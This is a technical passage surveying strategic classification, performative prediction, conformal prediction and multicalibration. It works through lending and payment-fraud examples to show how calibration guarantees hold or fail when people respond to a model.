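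Björkegren and colleagues also compared their resistant rule with retraining. In a simulation with three features, ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 once people responded. Retraining reduced this to 626, the next round raised it to 4,332, and the error was still rising and falling after 1,000 rounds. The resistant rule's error was 1.94. The team chose that simulation's parameters, but retraining did better in a second simulation based on the costs measured in Kenya. It came close to the resistant rule after about four rounds. Its predictions of income then got slightly worse, and its predictions of intelligence eventually became worse than with no retraining.

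### Which manipulable features to keep

As a simpler defence, many organisations drop the features that people can manipulate most easily. The US government has done this with some diagnoses in the formula that sets its Medicare payments to private insurers. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing features based only on how easily people can manipulate them is generally not the best policy.

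Dropping a feature removes one way to manipulate the score, but it also loses any predictive information the other features don't provide. Designers often fit the remaining features with ridge regression, which uses a single penalty to shrink all the weights. Smaller weights give people less reason to manipulate the features. A single penalty works well if the features are about equally easy to change, but if a few are much easier, it will be too weak for those or too strong for the rest.

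If an easily manipulated feature predicts well and the other features are about as easy to change, a designer may do better to keep it with a smaller weight than to drop it. Dropping it makes more sense when a correlated feature that is harder to manipulate can replace it.

Kaur and colleagues tested this on simulated Medicare data for 5,000 people, containing 30 diagnosis variables. A recent policy proposal would exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to insurers' inflated coding, and six of those groups appeared in the data. The researchers' method kept 25 of the 30 variables, including all six groups. After manipulation, its error was about 40% lower than that of ridge regression on all 30 variables, and it was also lower than under the proposed exclusions. The simulated insurers responded exactly as the method assumed, at known costs that were the same for every insurer.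 The result shows how much accuracy a crude exclusion rule can lose when the designer's model of behaviour is correct, but real insurers may respond differently.

### Deciding whether to apply

People can also respond to a rule by staying away. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, model a firm that screens job candidates with a classifier. Those who pass take an accurate but costly test, and the firm hires the ones who turn out to be qualified. Candidates do not know whether they are qualified. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes its precision, which is the share of those passing the screen who are qualified. If a job is worth 1 and the test costs the candidate c, applying is worthwhile when

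precision ≥ c.

With a cost of 0.7, a group with a precision of 0.69 sends nobody, and a group with 0.71 sends everyone.

The mix of applicants changes, while each person's features and the risk at given features stay the same. Suppose only one score band passes the screen, and it contains two groups of equal size. In the first group, 10% of people are unqualified, and in the second, 30% are, so a score of 20% is calibrated. If the test costs 0.8, the second group stays away because its precision is only 0.7. The share of applicants in the band who are unqualified then falls to 10%, so the score is wrong again, this time in the firm's favour.

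A firm that anticipates these decisions can use them. Horowitz and colleagues simulated candidates' choices on two public data sets. The first has four racial groups. When the test cost 0.7, an ordinary classifier was 85.2% accurate among applicants, and on average three of the groups applied. A classifier trained to anticipate who would apply was 91.1% accurate, but only about one group applied. The second data set has ten job categories, and no one applied under the ordinary classifier when the test cost 0.8.

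They also prove that a firm whose classifier can treat groups differently can keep away any group in which the share of qualified people is below c. High accuracy among applicants may therefore depend heavily on who did not apply. To limit this power, they propose requiring the same pass rate for every group. No group would then stay away while one with a smaller share of qualified people applied, and a government could subsidize the test for groups it wanted to encourage.

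In the model, candidates have no private knowledge of whether they are qualified. A thief who knows that a card is stolen knows more than the payment company, and will stay away only if the attempt isn't worth making. When candidates have this kind of private knowledge, self-selection can raise the error rate in a low score band instead of lowering it.

### Designing for the wrong costs

The weakest assumption in all this work is that the designer knows how hard it is for people to change their features. The lender in the one-feature example set its threshold at 0.8 because it knew applicants could raise x by 0.2. If they could raise it by 0.3, the lender would also approve everyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.6, whose average risk is 45%. If they could raise it by only 0.1, the lender would reject everyone who starts between 0.6 and 0.7, whom it wanted to approve.

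Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that a small error in the assumed cost function can make a rule fail badly. For any two different cost functions in the broad class they study, however similar, there is a population for which a perfect linear rule exists under each, but any rule that is perfect under one is wrong half the time under the other.

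That population is constructed as a worst case, so they also examine a more ordinary one, with two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Suppose the average member of each class is two standard deviations from the boundary between them. If the designer correctly judges how far people can move, the best rule has an error rate of 2.3%. By their formula, misjudging that distance by one standard deviation raises the error rate to 8%, and misjudging it by two raises it to 25%.

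Assuming the worst about manipulation can make a lender reject people it wants to accept. A lender who thinks applicants can raise x by 0.4 will set the threshold at 1. If they can raise it by only 0.2, the lender will turn away half of the people it wanted. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that manipulation sometimes helps the rule's designer, because qualified people whom the rule would wrongly reject can use it to get in.

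Rough estimates of how people will respond have often been good enough, at least in simulations. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their model of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong. When Björkegren and colleagues doubled the estimated costs and ignored interactions between features in a three-feature simulation, their method's squared error rose from 1.94 to 10.83, still far below the 3,961 of ordinary regression.

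*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) also reports a survey of how people would respond to rewards for different phone behaviours. Their answers implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as texts, whereas the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. According to the paper's online appendix, a rule for income based on the survey costs would have a predicted error of $3.64 with the formula revealed, compared with $3.88 for LASSO and $3.59 for a rule based on the measured costs. For intelligence, the survey costs brought no improvement. Bad cost estimates are often better than none, but a designer who relies on a single estimate has no guarantee of improvement.

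### Preparing for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the designer choose a set of plausible costs, wide enough to include the true one, and then find the rule whose worst error over that set is smallest:

minimize over rules (maximum over plausible costs of the error).

This is practical for linear rules because the damage depends on one number, the most that a person can raise their score. For any rule, an algorithm can search over that number to find the most harmful costs in the set. It then adjusts the weights to do better against those costs, and repeats. The method penalizes a weight more heavily when its feature is easy to change. With enough data and computation, the rule's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible, where loss is a standard substitute for the error rate that is easier to optimize. The guarantee still holds if costs later change within the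 set, which suits a designer who has only one attempt, such as a regulator.

Allowing for a range of possible costs gives the lender a worse rule than knowing the actual costs would. If the lender knew exactly how far applicants could raise x, it would make no mistakes. If it knows only that they can raise x by between 0.1 and 0.3, the best threshold is still 0.8, but the lender may make the wrong decision about up to 10% of applicants. If the range is 0 to 0.4, that rises to 20%. The calibration claim also becomes less precise. Applicants who report 0.8, and have a score of 20%, would have an average risk of 25% to 35% in the narrower case and 20% to 40% in the wider one. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore advise making the set of possible costs no larger than necessary.

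Kaur and colleagues give an example in which one drawback of limiting manipulation is lost accuracy. A score depends on one feature with a weight of 1, and manipulation raises the score by between 0.5 and 2.5. The designer can subtract the midpoint, 1.5, from every score, but the result can still be off by 1, which adds 1 to the squared error. If the designer instead halves the weight, manipulation raises the score by a quarter as much, because people have half as much reason to change the feature and each change has half the effect. The worst case then adds 0.64 to the squared error. Of that, 0.25 comes from using the feature too little, and that error remains even if nobody manipulates the feature.

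For fraud, it is hard to choose a range of manipulation costs. The team in Kenya could measure costs because consenting participants responded to random rewards, but a payment company can't run that experiment on card thieves. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using market prices where they exist. One index of online black markets listed 1,000 Instagram likes at $6 and 1,000 retweets at $25, which suggests that retweets are harder to fake. Such prices can fall suddenly when a new tool appears, as happened when generative AI made convincing sign-up data easy to produce. A thief whose payment already looks honest also has nothing to change, so no range of manipulation costs limits how many such payments arrive.

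## The case for making claims about the population a model produces

Performative prediction treats the mix of cases as depending on the model in use, and aims for a claim that holds for the mix that model produces. It does not require an estimate of how hard each change is for people to make. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

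Let f be a model and D(f) the population of features and outcomes that appears once a company starts using it. A calibration claim about f should hold under D(f), and the older data that the company used to build f are only a starting point. D(f) can differ from the older data because people best respond to a published rule, but it can also differ without any strategic behavior. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a bank charges more interest to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from strategic classification mainly by assuming that the population changes smoothly with the model, instead of making assumptions about what people want.

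### Stable and optimal models

Write Risk(f, D(g)) for the average loss of model f on the population that model g produces. A model f* is performatively stable if

f* minimizes Risk(f, D(f*)) over all f,

so a team that retrains on the population f* produces gets f* back. A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes Risk(f, D(f)), the loss of each model on its own population. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, neither property implies the other in general.

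The lender from the previous section shows the difference. Its applicants have a default risk of 1 − x and can overstate x by up to 0.2, and it wants to approve only those with a risk of 40% or lower. At a threshold of 0.6, applicants who report exactly 0.6 default 50% of the time, so the lender retrains and raises the threshold to 0.61. Applicants then report 0.61, and the lender retrains again. The threshold stops rising at 0.7, because applicants who report 0.7 have true values between 0.5 and 0.7 and an average risk of 40%.

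The lender now has no reason in its own data to change, and a score of 40% for that group is calibrated. Yet the lender is approving people with risks of up to 50%. The optimal threshold is still 0.8 and is also stable, but retraining that starts from 0.6 stops before reaching it.

Researchers often settle for stability because it is much easier to check than optimality. A team can check stability using only the population its current model produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the team would have to compare every possible model, each on the population it would produce.

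### When repeated retraining settles down

Suppose fraudsters avoid payments that look risky, so that the fraud rate in one band is 4% minus the band's score. A score of 2% is stable because it produces a fraud rate of 2%. But a team that starts with a score of 1% measures a fraud rate of 3%, raises the score to 3%, and then measures 1%. The score keeps alternating between 1% and 3% and is always wrong by two percentage points. If fraudsters respond half as strongly, so that the rate is 3% minus half the score, the same team's score moves from 1% to 2.5%, then 1.75%, then 2.125%, and approaches 2%.

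In general, if the fraud rate is a + b × score, the stable score is a/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by b. Retraining therefore converges when b is between −1 and 1. For more complicated models, the standard results require the population's sensitivity to the model to be small relative to the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an earlier survey, describes similar results for several models that retrain at the same time. When the response is too strong, retraining can swing endlessly, as it does in Björkegren and colleagues' three-feature simulation.

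Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when the response is strong. The method adds a penalty δ on large predictions, so that

next score = (a + b × score)/(1 + δ),

which converges when b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the alternating score settles at 1.6%. The fraud rate at that score is 2.4%, however, so the penalty has stopped the swings at the price of calibration.

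Hardt also shows how to recover the stable score from two rounds of retraining, since b is the ratio of one change in the score to the previous change. In the example without a penalty, the score rises by two points and then falls by two, so b is −1, a is 4% and the stable score is 2%. Hardt shows that if a and b vary between rounds, the ratio no longer identifies b, and there may be no single stable point. A fraud team has little reason to expect a and b to stay the same, because fraudsters also learn from each round.

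### Sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability

A calibrated score gives a probability, while conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true outcome.

Suppose a lender has 99 past applicants with known outcomes, none of whom it used to train its model. It scores how surprising each outcome was as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new applicant, it predicts a set containing every outcome that would score 0.7 or less, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 10% risk of default gets the set {repay}, and one with an 80% risk gets {default}. At 40%, both outcomes qualify, so the set is {repay, default},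 which is always correct but useless because it rules nothing out.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, their surprise is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true outcome. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but it fails if the new applicant comes from a different population, as happens when people respond to the model.

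### Coverage at equilibrium and the threshold at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when conformal prediction can guarantee coverage in the population that a stable model produces. They call that population the equilibrium. Their answer depends on the sensitivity L, defined by

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × distance between f and g.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any event. If L is 0.5 and two models are 0.1 apart, the probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points between their populations.

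Their lending example shows where L comes from. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, and getting a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ. Moving the threshold affects only applicants with scores between the old and new thresholds. If B is the highest density of applicants at any score, then L = λB. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, B is 1, so a loan effect of 20 percentage points gives L = 0.2. If the density near the threshold is four times as high, L is 0.8, and at five times it reaches 1.

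When L is below 1, the bank can retrain until the model is close to stable, deploy it, and calibrate the sets on fresh cases. If the final model is within a distance ε of the stable one, coverage at equilibrium is at least the target minus Lε. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%.

Feedback increases the amount of data needed because it amplifies errors. Suppose the default rate is a + L × the predicted rate. The equilibrium rate is then a/(1 − L), so an error of one percentage point in a becomes two points when L = 0.5 and ten points when L = 0.9. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the bank needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data for the same precision, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method giving informative sets can avoid this order of growth in the worst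 case. Their method for losses without convenient curvature needs up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

At L = 1 or above, no finite amount of data can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments in which all applicants look alike and the lender predicts a single default rate. In the first, the actual rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction, capped at 99.9%. In the second, it is always 0.1 points below, with a minimum of 0.1%. A lender that predicts 50% will see 50.1% or 49.9%, which are very hard to tell apart. But the only stable prediction is 99.9% in the first environment and 0.1% in the second. The right set is therefore {default} in the first and {repay} in the second, so a lender that cannot tell which environment it is in must include both outcomes or risk being wrong almost every time.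 For any sample size, some pair of environments is similar enough to cause this problem.

This is a worst-case result, so a particular environment with L above 1 may still be manageable. Hardt's method can find a stable point under strong feedback because it assumes a simple formula for the response, while Mahrous and Di Pietro allow any response within the sensitivity limit. They recommend that a lender without such a formula reduce L by limiting how strongly the model affects decisions.

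A test of the equilibrium method used a public credit data set, Give Me Some Credit, with simulated manipulation added and a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the unmanipulated data, had coverage well below 90% as manipulation grew stronger, while its prediction intervals barely changed in width. The equilibrium method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider.

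A purely synthetic test measured the cost in data. To bring the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points, the method needed roughly

107/(1 − L)² + 97

cases. That is about 200 cases without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increases are smaller than the theoretical factors of 4 and 11 because part of the cost does not depend on L. These tests support the mathematics, but the researchers chose the formulas by which the simulated populations responded, so they are weak evidence about real borrowers.

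### Controlling risk at every step

A bank may be unwilling to wait for equilibrium if the models it uses along the way cause losses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold so strict that the loss is zero and relax it in stages. At each stage, the new threshold must satisfy

estimated loss + sampling margin + τ × size of the step ≤ target.

The last term allows for the population's response to the new threshold. Suppose the target is 5%, the estimated loss at the new threshold is 3% on current data, and the sampling margin is one percentage point. That leaves one point for the population's response, so with τ = 0.5 the threshold can move by at most 0.02. With high probability, the expected loss stays within the target at every stage.

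This requires τ to be larger than γ, the most the distribution of losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field. The procedure also starts at the strictest threshold, which approves nobody, so a real bank would see no loan outcomes and would need data from elsewhere to take the first step.

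The guarantee covers an average loss over all cases. If the loss counts approved applicants who default, the average loss is the share of all applicants who are approved and then default. When the bank approves 2% of applicants and half of those approved default, that share is 1%, although the error rate within the approved band is 50%.

### Calibrating against a list of alterations

The method in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) starts from a user's list of the ways people might alter their features, and does not rely on an equilibrium or a value of L. It tries every listed alteration on each calibration case and records the most surprising result for that case, then proceeds as in ordinary conformal prediction. The resulting sets have the promised coverage under all the listed alterations at once. The method assumes that alterations leave the true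 outcome unchanged and that the list is close to what people really do.

The main tests used data about student dropout, spam and online shopping, with a target coverage of 90%. After simulated alterations, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 15% and 76% of cases, while the strategic version covered between 87% and 92%. Repeated retraining alone was not enough, since in one spam test it raised the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction only from 15% to 40%.

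The strategic version's protection made the sets larger. In the same spam test, which has only two possible labels, it added an average of 1.06 labels per set for an ordinary model and 0.38 for a retrained one. It also generally failed when people put more effort into altering their features than the user had planned for, although planning for a high enough level of effort sometimes protected against even higher levels.

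Csillag and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees coverage separately for each true outcome, which can limit the miss rate. Suppose a payment passes only if its set is {honest}. If at least 90% of fraudulent payments have "fraud" in their set, at most 10% of them can pass. This guarantee still holds when the number of frauds increases, provided the fraudsters use listed alterations and start from the same mix of frauds as the calibration data. The guarantee does not limit the band error rate, which rises with the number of frauds.

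### Scoring rules that reward false forecasts

All these methods need a way to judge predictions. The usual one is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but it can fail when predictions affect decisions. A common example is the Brier score, −(f − y)² for a forecast f and an outcome y of 0 or 1, where scores closer to zero are better.

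*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two possible actions. The first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%, and a decision maker takes whichever action is forecast as more likely to succeed. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to about −0.19. The false forecast scores better because the second action's outcome is easier to predict, and the false forecast is never tested because the first action isn't taken.

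A fraud vendor could have the same incentive if a merchant evaluates it only on approved payments. By exaggerating the risk of payments that are hard to predict, the vendor could get them blocked and improve its measured accuracy. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, in a broad class of settings where forecasts affect actions, ordinary scoring rules cannot always make correct forecasts the forecaster's best choice.

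They propose two remedies. One rewards the forecaster mainly according to how well the decision turns out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. The other estimates and removes the part of the score that comes from unavoidable uncertainty. If p is the true probability, the expected Brier loss is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p),

and only the first term measures the forecaster's error. In the example, both forecasters would then score zero, so lying would no longer pay but would still go unpunished. Punishing it requires the decision maker to take each action at least some of the time, as Stripe did when it released a random share of blocked payments.

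### Unknown sensitivity and populations that never settle

Claims about equilibrium are hard to make in practice, mainly because companies rarely know how their populations respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world, although a few come close for cases where only outcomes change. Most experiments add an invented response to a fixed data set.

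Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. But L is a maximum over all pairs of models, so a pilot that compares a few models can only give a lower bound on L. A bank that underestimates L will collect too little data. If it believes L is 0.8, it will collect 25 times the usual amount, but it needs 100 times the usual amount if L is actually 0.9.

L can also be very large when someone chooses where to send cases. Suppose an intermediary sends a group of payments to whichever of two processors scores them lower, and these payments make up 10% of one processor's traffic. If that processor would lose them all by raising their score 0.2 percentage points, a change of 0.002 in the model shifts the population by 0.1. Measured this way, L is at least 0.1/0.002 = 50.

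Fraudsters create a more basic problem for the theory, because D(f) assigns only one population to each model. A gang that buys a new batch of stolen cards can change the mix of payments while the model stays the same. No value of L allows for this change, because the distance between a model and itself is zero.

Even honest populations may take too long to settle. Traffic can adjust to a navigation system within hours, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that loan applicants may take years to change their finances and apply again. They describe an extension in which only part of the population responds in each period. If a fifth of the applicants who have not yet adapted do so each month, about a quarter of all applicants will still not have adapted after six months. A bank that calibrates its model at that point is measuring a temporary mix of applicants, and retraining the model starts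 the adjustment again.

### Average coverage and bad score bands

Reaching equilibrium would still not guarantee that the low score bands are safe. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that their coverage guarantee holds on average over the whole population and may fail for particular subgroups. Suppose that at equilibrium 8,000 of 10,000 applicants get the set {repay, default} and the other 2,000 get {repay}. If 1,000 of those 2,000 default, the sets contain the true outcome for 9,000 applicants, so coverage is exactly 90% even though half of the applicants the lender classed as certain to repay have defaulted.

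A lender could calibrate separately for different groups, and Csillag and colleagues have a version of their method that does this. But they define groups by people's features before any alteration, while a low score band contains whoever scores low afterwards. An applicant who starts in a risky group and manipulates their way into the band still counts towards the risky group's guarantee. The guarantee can therefore hold for every original group even when most of the errors fall in the band that the lender approves without review.

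## The case for calibration across many populations at once

The intermediary in the 10,000-payment example profits because one score covers payments with different true risks. A developer can correct this without predicting what the intermediary will do or waiting for traffic to settle. If the score is right for parcel-locker payments and for all the others, it stays right on average however many of each kind arrive. Computer scientists have formalized this idea as multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated within many groups of cases at once.

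### Variation of risk inside a score band

Grouping loss measures how much the true risk varies among cases with the same score. Write Q for the true risk P(Y = 1 | X). For squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of Q among cases with the same score, averaged over all scores. It is one of three parts in a decomposition that Perez-Lebel and colleagues use:

expected squared error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

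The calibration loss is the average squared gap between each score and the share of cases with that score that turn out bad. The irreducible loss is the average of Q(1 − Q), the uncertainty that remains even when Q is known.

In the example, nine tenths of the payments have a risk 1.5 percentage points below the average, and one tenth have a risk 13.5 points above it, so

grouping loss = 0.9 × 0.015² + 0.1 × 0.135² = 0.002025.

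The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 4.5 percentage points. The calibration loss is zero.

The standard deviation of true risk, Q, limits how much harm selection on visible features can do. Let w be the factor by which each kind of payment's share of the band changes, which is 10 for locker payments and 0 for the rest. The band's error rate rises by the covariance of w and Q, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is 3, so the rise is at most 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 points, which is exactly the rise from 2% to 15.5%. If true risk in the band had a standard deviation of half a point, equally strong selection could add at most 1.5 points.

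Nobody observes Q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They train a decision tree on half of the data to divide each score band into regions, then compare the regions' outcome rates in the other half. The variance between regions cannot exceed the grouping loss, because it leaves out the variation inside each region. If a tree split the 10,000 payments into equal halves and all the locker payments fell in one of them, the halves would have fraud rates of 3.5% and 0.5%. The variance between those rates would be 0.000225, a ninth of the true grouping loss. Sampling noise also makes the regions' rates differ, which would inflate the estimate, so the method subtracts the noise's expected effect.

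They applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On 30,000 pictures of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. One recalibrated network was strongly overconfident on some of the pictures and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. On ordinary photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss only on topics it had not been trained on.

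These results suggest that a test on familiar data can miss variation that an actor later exploits, although nobody chose the unfamiliar pictures to cause errors. A low estimate also gives little reassurance, because a lower bound near zero does not prove that a band is uniform.

### Recalibration leaves merged cases together

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that better calibration may not improve decisions at all. In the main experiment, a monitor watched an AI agent carry out simulated household tasks and chose whether to let it continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret, the average value lost compared with the best action, stayed at 0.318 even after the team chose new thresholds.

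Platt scaling changes the numbers but keeps their order, so it cannot separate two cases with the same score. A second score, which predicted failure, gave similar values to cases with different best actions. Among cases scoring above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and no threshold separated the two. Isotonic regression raised regret for this score from 0.358 to 0.462 because it gave some cases with different scores the same value.

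Changing what the monitor learned to predict helped far more. With the same features and decision procedure, a monitor trained to predict the value of handing over had a regret of 0.094, compared with 0.513 for one trained to predict failure. The gains were smaller on three other benchmarks, and the experiment had no adversary. But a payment company has the same problem when one score covers both locker payments and safer ones, and it has to separate the two to solve the problem.

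### Calibration within every group in a collection

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a protection against discrimination. A bank could score everyone in a poor community at the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The score would be calibrated for the community, but the bank would turn away members very likely to repay. Calibration within every possible group would prevent this, but it amounts to perfect prediction, which can't be learned from a small sample.

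The compromise is to choose a collection of groups in advance. The groups can overlap, and the collection might include every group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in the collection, up to a small tolerance.

A more general definition, which Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) use in *HappyMap*, replaces the groups with functions c of the score and the features:

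|average of c(S, X) × (S − Y)| ≤ α for every c in the collection.

If c is 1 for locker payments scored at 2% and 0 for everything else, the left side is the average error in that group multiplied by the group's share of all cases.

A basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any score, even one that is the same for every case.
2. For each group and each score band, compare the average score with the share of cases that turned out bad.
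3. If a gap, multiplied by the share of cases it affects, is larger than α, shift the scores of those cases to close it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such gap remains.

In the 2% band, the algorithm would first raise the scores of the locker payments to 15.5% and then lower the scores of the others to 0.5%. The first correction reduces the squared error in the band by 0.1 × 0.135² and the second by 0.9 × 0.015². These two reductions add up to the whole grouping loss.

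The same arithmetic shows why the algorithm stops. Closing a gap g for a share m of the cases lowers the overall squared error by mg². Since mg is above α and m is at most 1, each correction lowers the error by at least α². The squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are at most 1/α² corrections, or 10,000 when α is 0.01.

Finding the groups for which a score is miscalibrated is harder than correcting the score for them. A rich collection contains far too many groups to check one at a time, so practical methods train a second model, called an auditor, to predict where the first is wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is in general as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding a good rule of a given kind when none fits perfectly.

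Calibrating across many populations also requires a lot of data. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows quickly as the smallest group shrinks. Feng and colleagues put the minimum for methods that revise a model in this way at tens or even hundreds of thousands of observations. Large payment companies have far more payments than that, but few of them are fraudulent. At the average European rate of 0.015%, 100,000 card payments include about 15 fraudulent ones.

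### Universal adaptability

Multicalibration also helps with populations the developer has never seen. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows this and compares multicalibration with propensity scoring. Propensity scoring is a form of importance weighting, so an analyst has to repeat it for every new population. With multicalibration, a developer can train one predictor on one source of data and use it for many populations.

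The proof is short. Let w(X) be how many times more common a case with features X is in the new population. If the risk at given features has not changed, then

average of (S − Y) in the new population = average of w(X) × (S − Y) in the old one.

If w is one of the functions in the collection, multicalibration guarantees that the right side is between −α and α. The developer does not need to know which w the intermediary will choose, because the guarantee holds for every function in the collection. If the collection does not contain w but contains a function h close to it, the error is at most α plus the average of |w − h|, because |S − Y| is at most 1.

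This guarantee covers the average error over the whole new population, so a score could still be too low in one band and too high in another. To extend the guarantee to each band, the collection must also contain the product of each w with each band's indicator. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a predictor calibrated against such products remains multicalibrated in the new population. The tolerance grows with the distance between w and the nearest re-weighting that the collection can express.

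For small groups, a tolerance that seems strict can permit large errors. Suppose the 1,000 locker payments with a score of 2% came from a history of a million payments, so their share is 0.001. With α = 0.001, the average error in the group could be as large as 0.001/0.001, or 100 percentage points, so the guarantee would rule out no error at all. To keep the error within one point, α has to be 0.00001. Sampling error also limits what the developer can detect. With 100 payments and a true fraud rate of 2%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect an error of one point. An intermediary can pick a group this small and make it most of the traffic.

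### How quickly the corrections converge

Ye and Li study boosting versions of the algorithm, in which each round adds a correction in the direction that the auditor finds. For smooth losses in general, they prove that the gap between the predictor's loss and its eventual limit is at most proportional to 1/B after B rounds, so a tenfold reduction may take ten times as many rounds. For squared error, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, so every further tenfold reduction takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds.

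The final predictor can be calibrated for more than the auditor directly checks. In the limit, the guarantee extends to every function that sums of the auditor's corrections can approximate. This class is very large when the auditor uses small decision trees, so the guarantee covers many re-weightings. If the auditor can only shift the scores of a fixed list of groups, the guarantee covers only combinations of those groups.

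In practice, the algorithm stops when the largest violation on validation data, relative to the size of the function involved, falls below α. Ye and Li prove that, with enough data, every violation in the covered class is then below

(2α/κ) × size of the function.

κ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how close the auditor comes to finding the worst violation. If κ is 0.5, for example, the bound is twice what it would be with a perfect auditor. The theorem assumes a minimum value of κ, so a weak auditor that finds nothing wrong has not shown that the predictor is sound.

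Their simulations illustrate how much the auditor matters. Random forests often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger errors within groups. When the algorithm did not divide people into groups, auditors that could only shift whole score bands helped a little, while auditors based on trees or linear formulas greatly reduced both overall and within-group error. Too many rounds caused overfitting. Adding groups and bands improved calibration but could slightly raise overall error, especially when each cell held few cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, so the loss here probably comes from estimating many corrections with limited data.

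### Tests that search for a badly calibrated group

A company that buys a score may not be able to change it but can test it. Feng and colleagues test for any group in which the predicted risk is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance. They train several models on part of the data to predict the original model's errors. They sort the remaining cases from the largest predicted error to the smallest and keep a running total of the actual errors beyond the tolerance, weighted by the predicted errors. If a badly calibrated group exists and the models can detect it, the total rises through that group and then levels off or falls. To control the rate of false alarms, the test compares the peak with peaks from simulated outcomes in which the score is wrong by exactly the tolerance.

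With a tolerance of five percentage points, the test found that a San Francisco hospital's readmission model overestimated risk, apparently for a small group of patients, and that a toxic-comment classifier underestimated risk much more widely. Five points is too loose for low fraud scores, because a group scored at 2% could have a fraud rate of 6.9%, well above the merchant's break-even rate of 3.8%, and still be within the tolerance.

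The result also depends on the auditing model. In simulations, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because the first had already extracted most of what that method can find. An actor who uses a different method, or knows the business better, may find a group that the tester missed. The test can therefore reveal a group for which a score is unreliable, but passing it does not prove that no such group exists.

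*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a related measure, based on the worst error found in any group. The team's software forms groups by repeatedly picking a feature at random and splitting the cases at its median. For each group, it finds the range of scores with the largest total error and divides that error by the amount expected from chance. The measure is the highest of these ratios, converted to the same scale as the error for the full population.

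The division is necessary because small groups often look miscalibrated by chance. Ten payments with a true risk of 2% have an 18% chance of including at least one fraud, which puts the observed rate at 10% or more. For a group of ten, a rate of 10% is less than two standard deviations from 2%. The locker payments, with 155 frauds in 1,000, are about 30 standard deviations away. Guy and colleagues found that the measure becomes noisy without the division.

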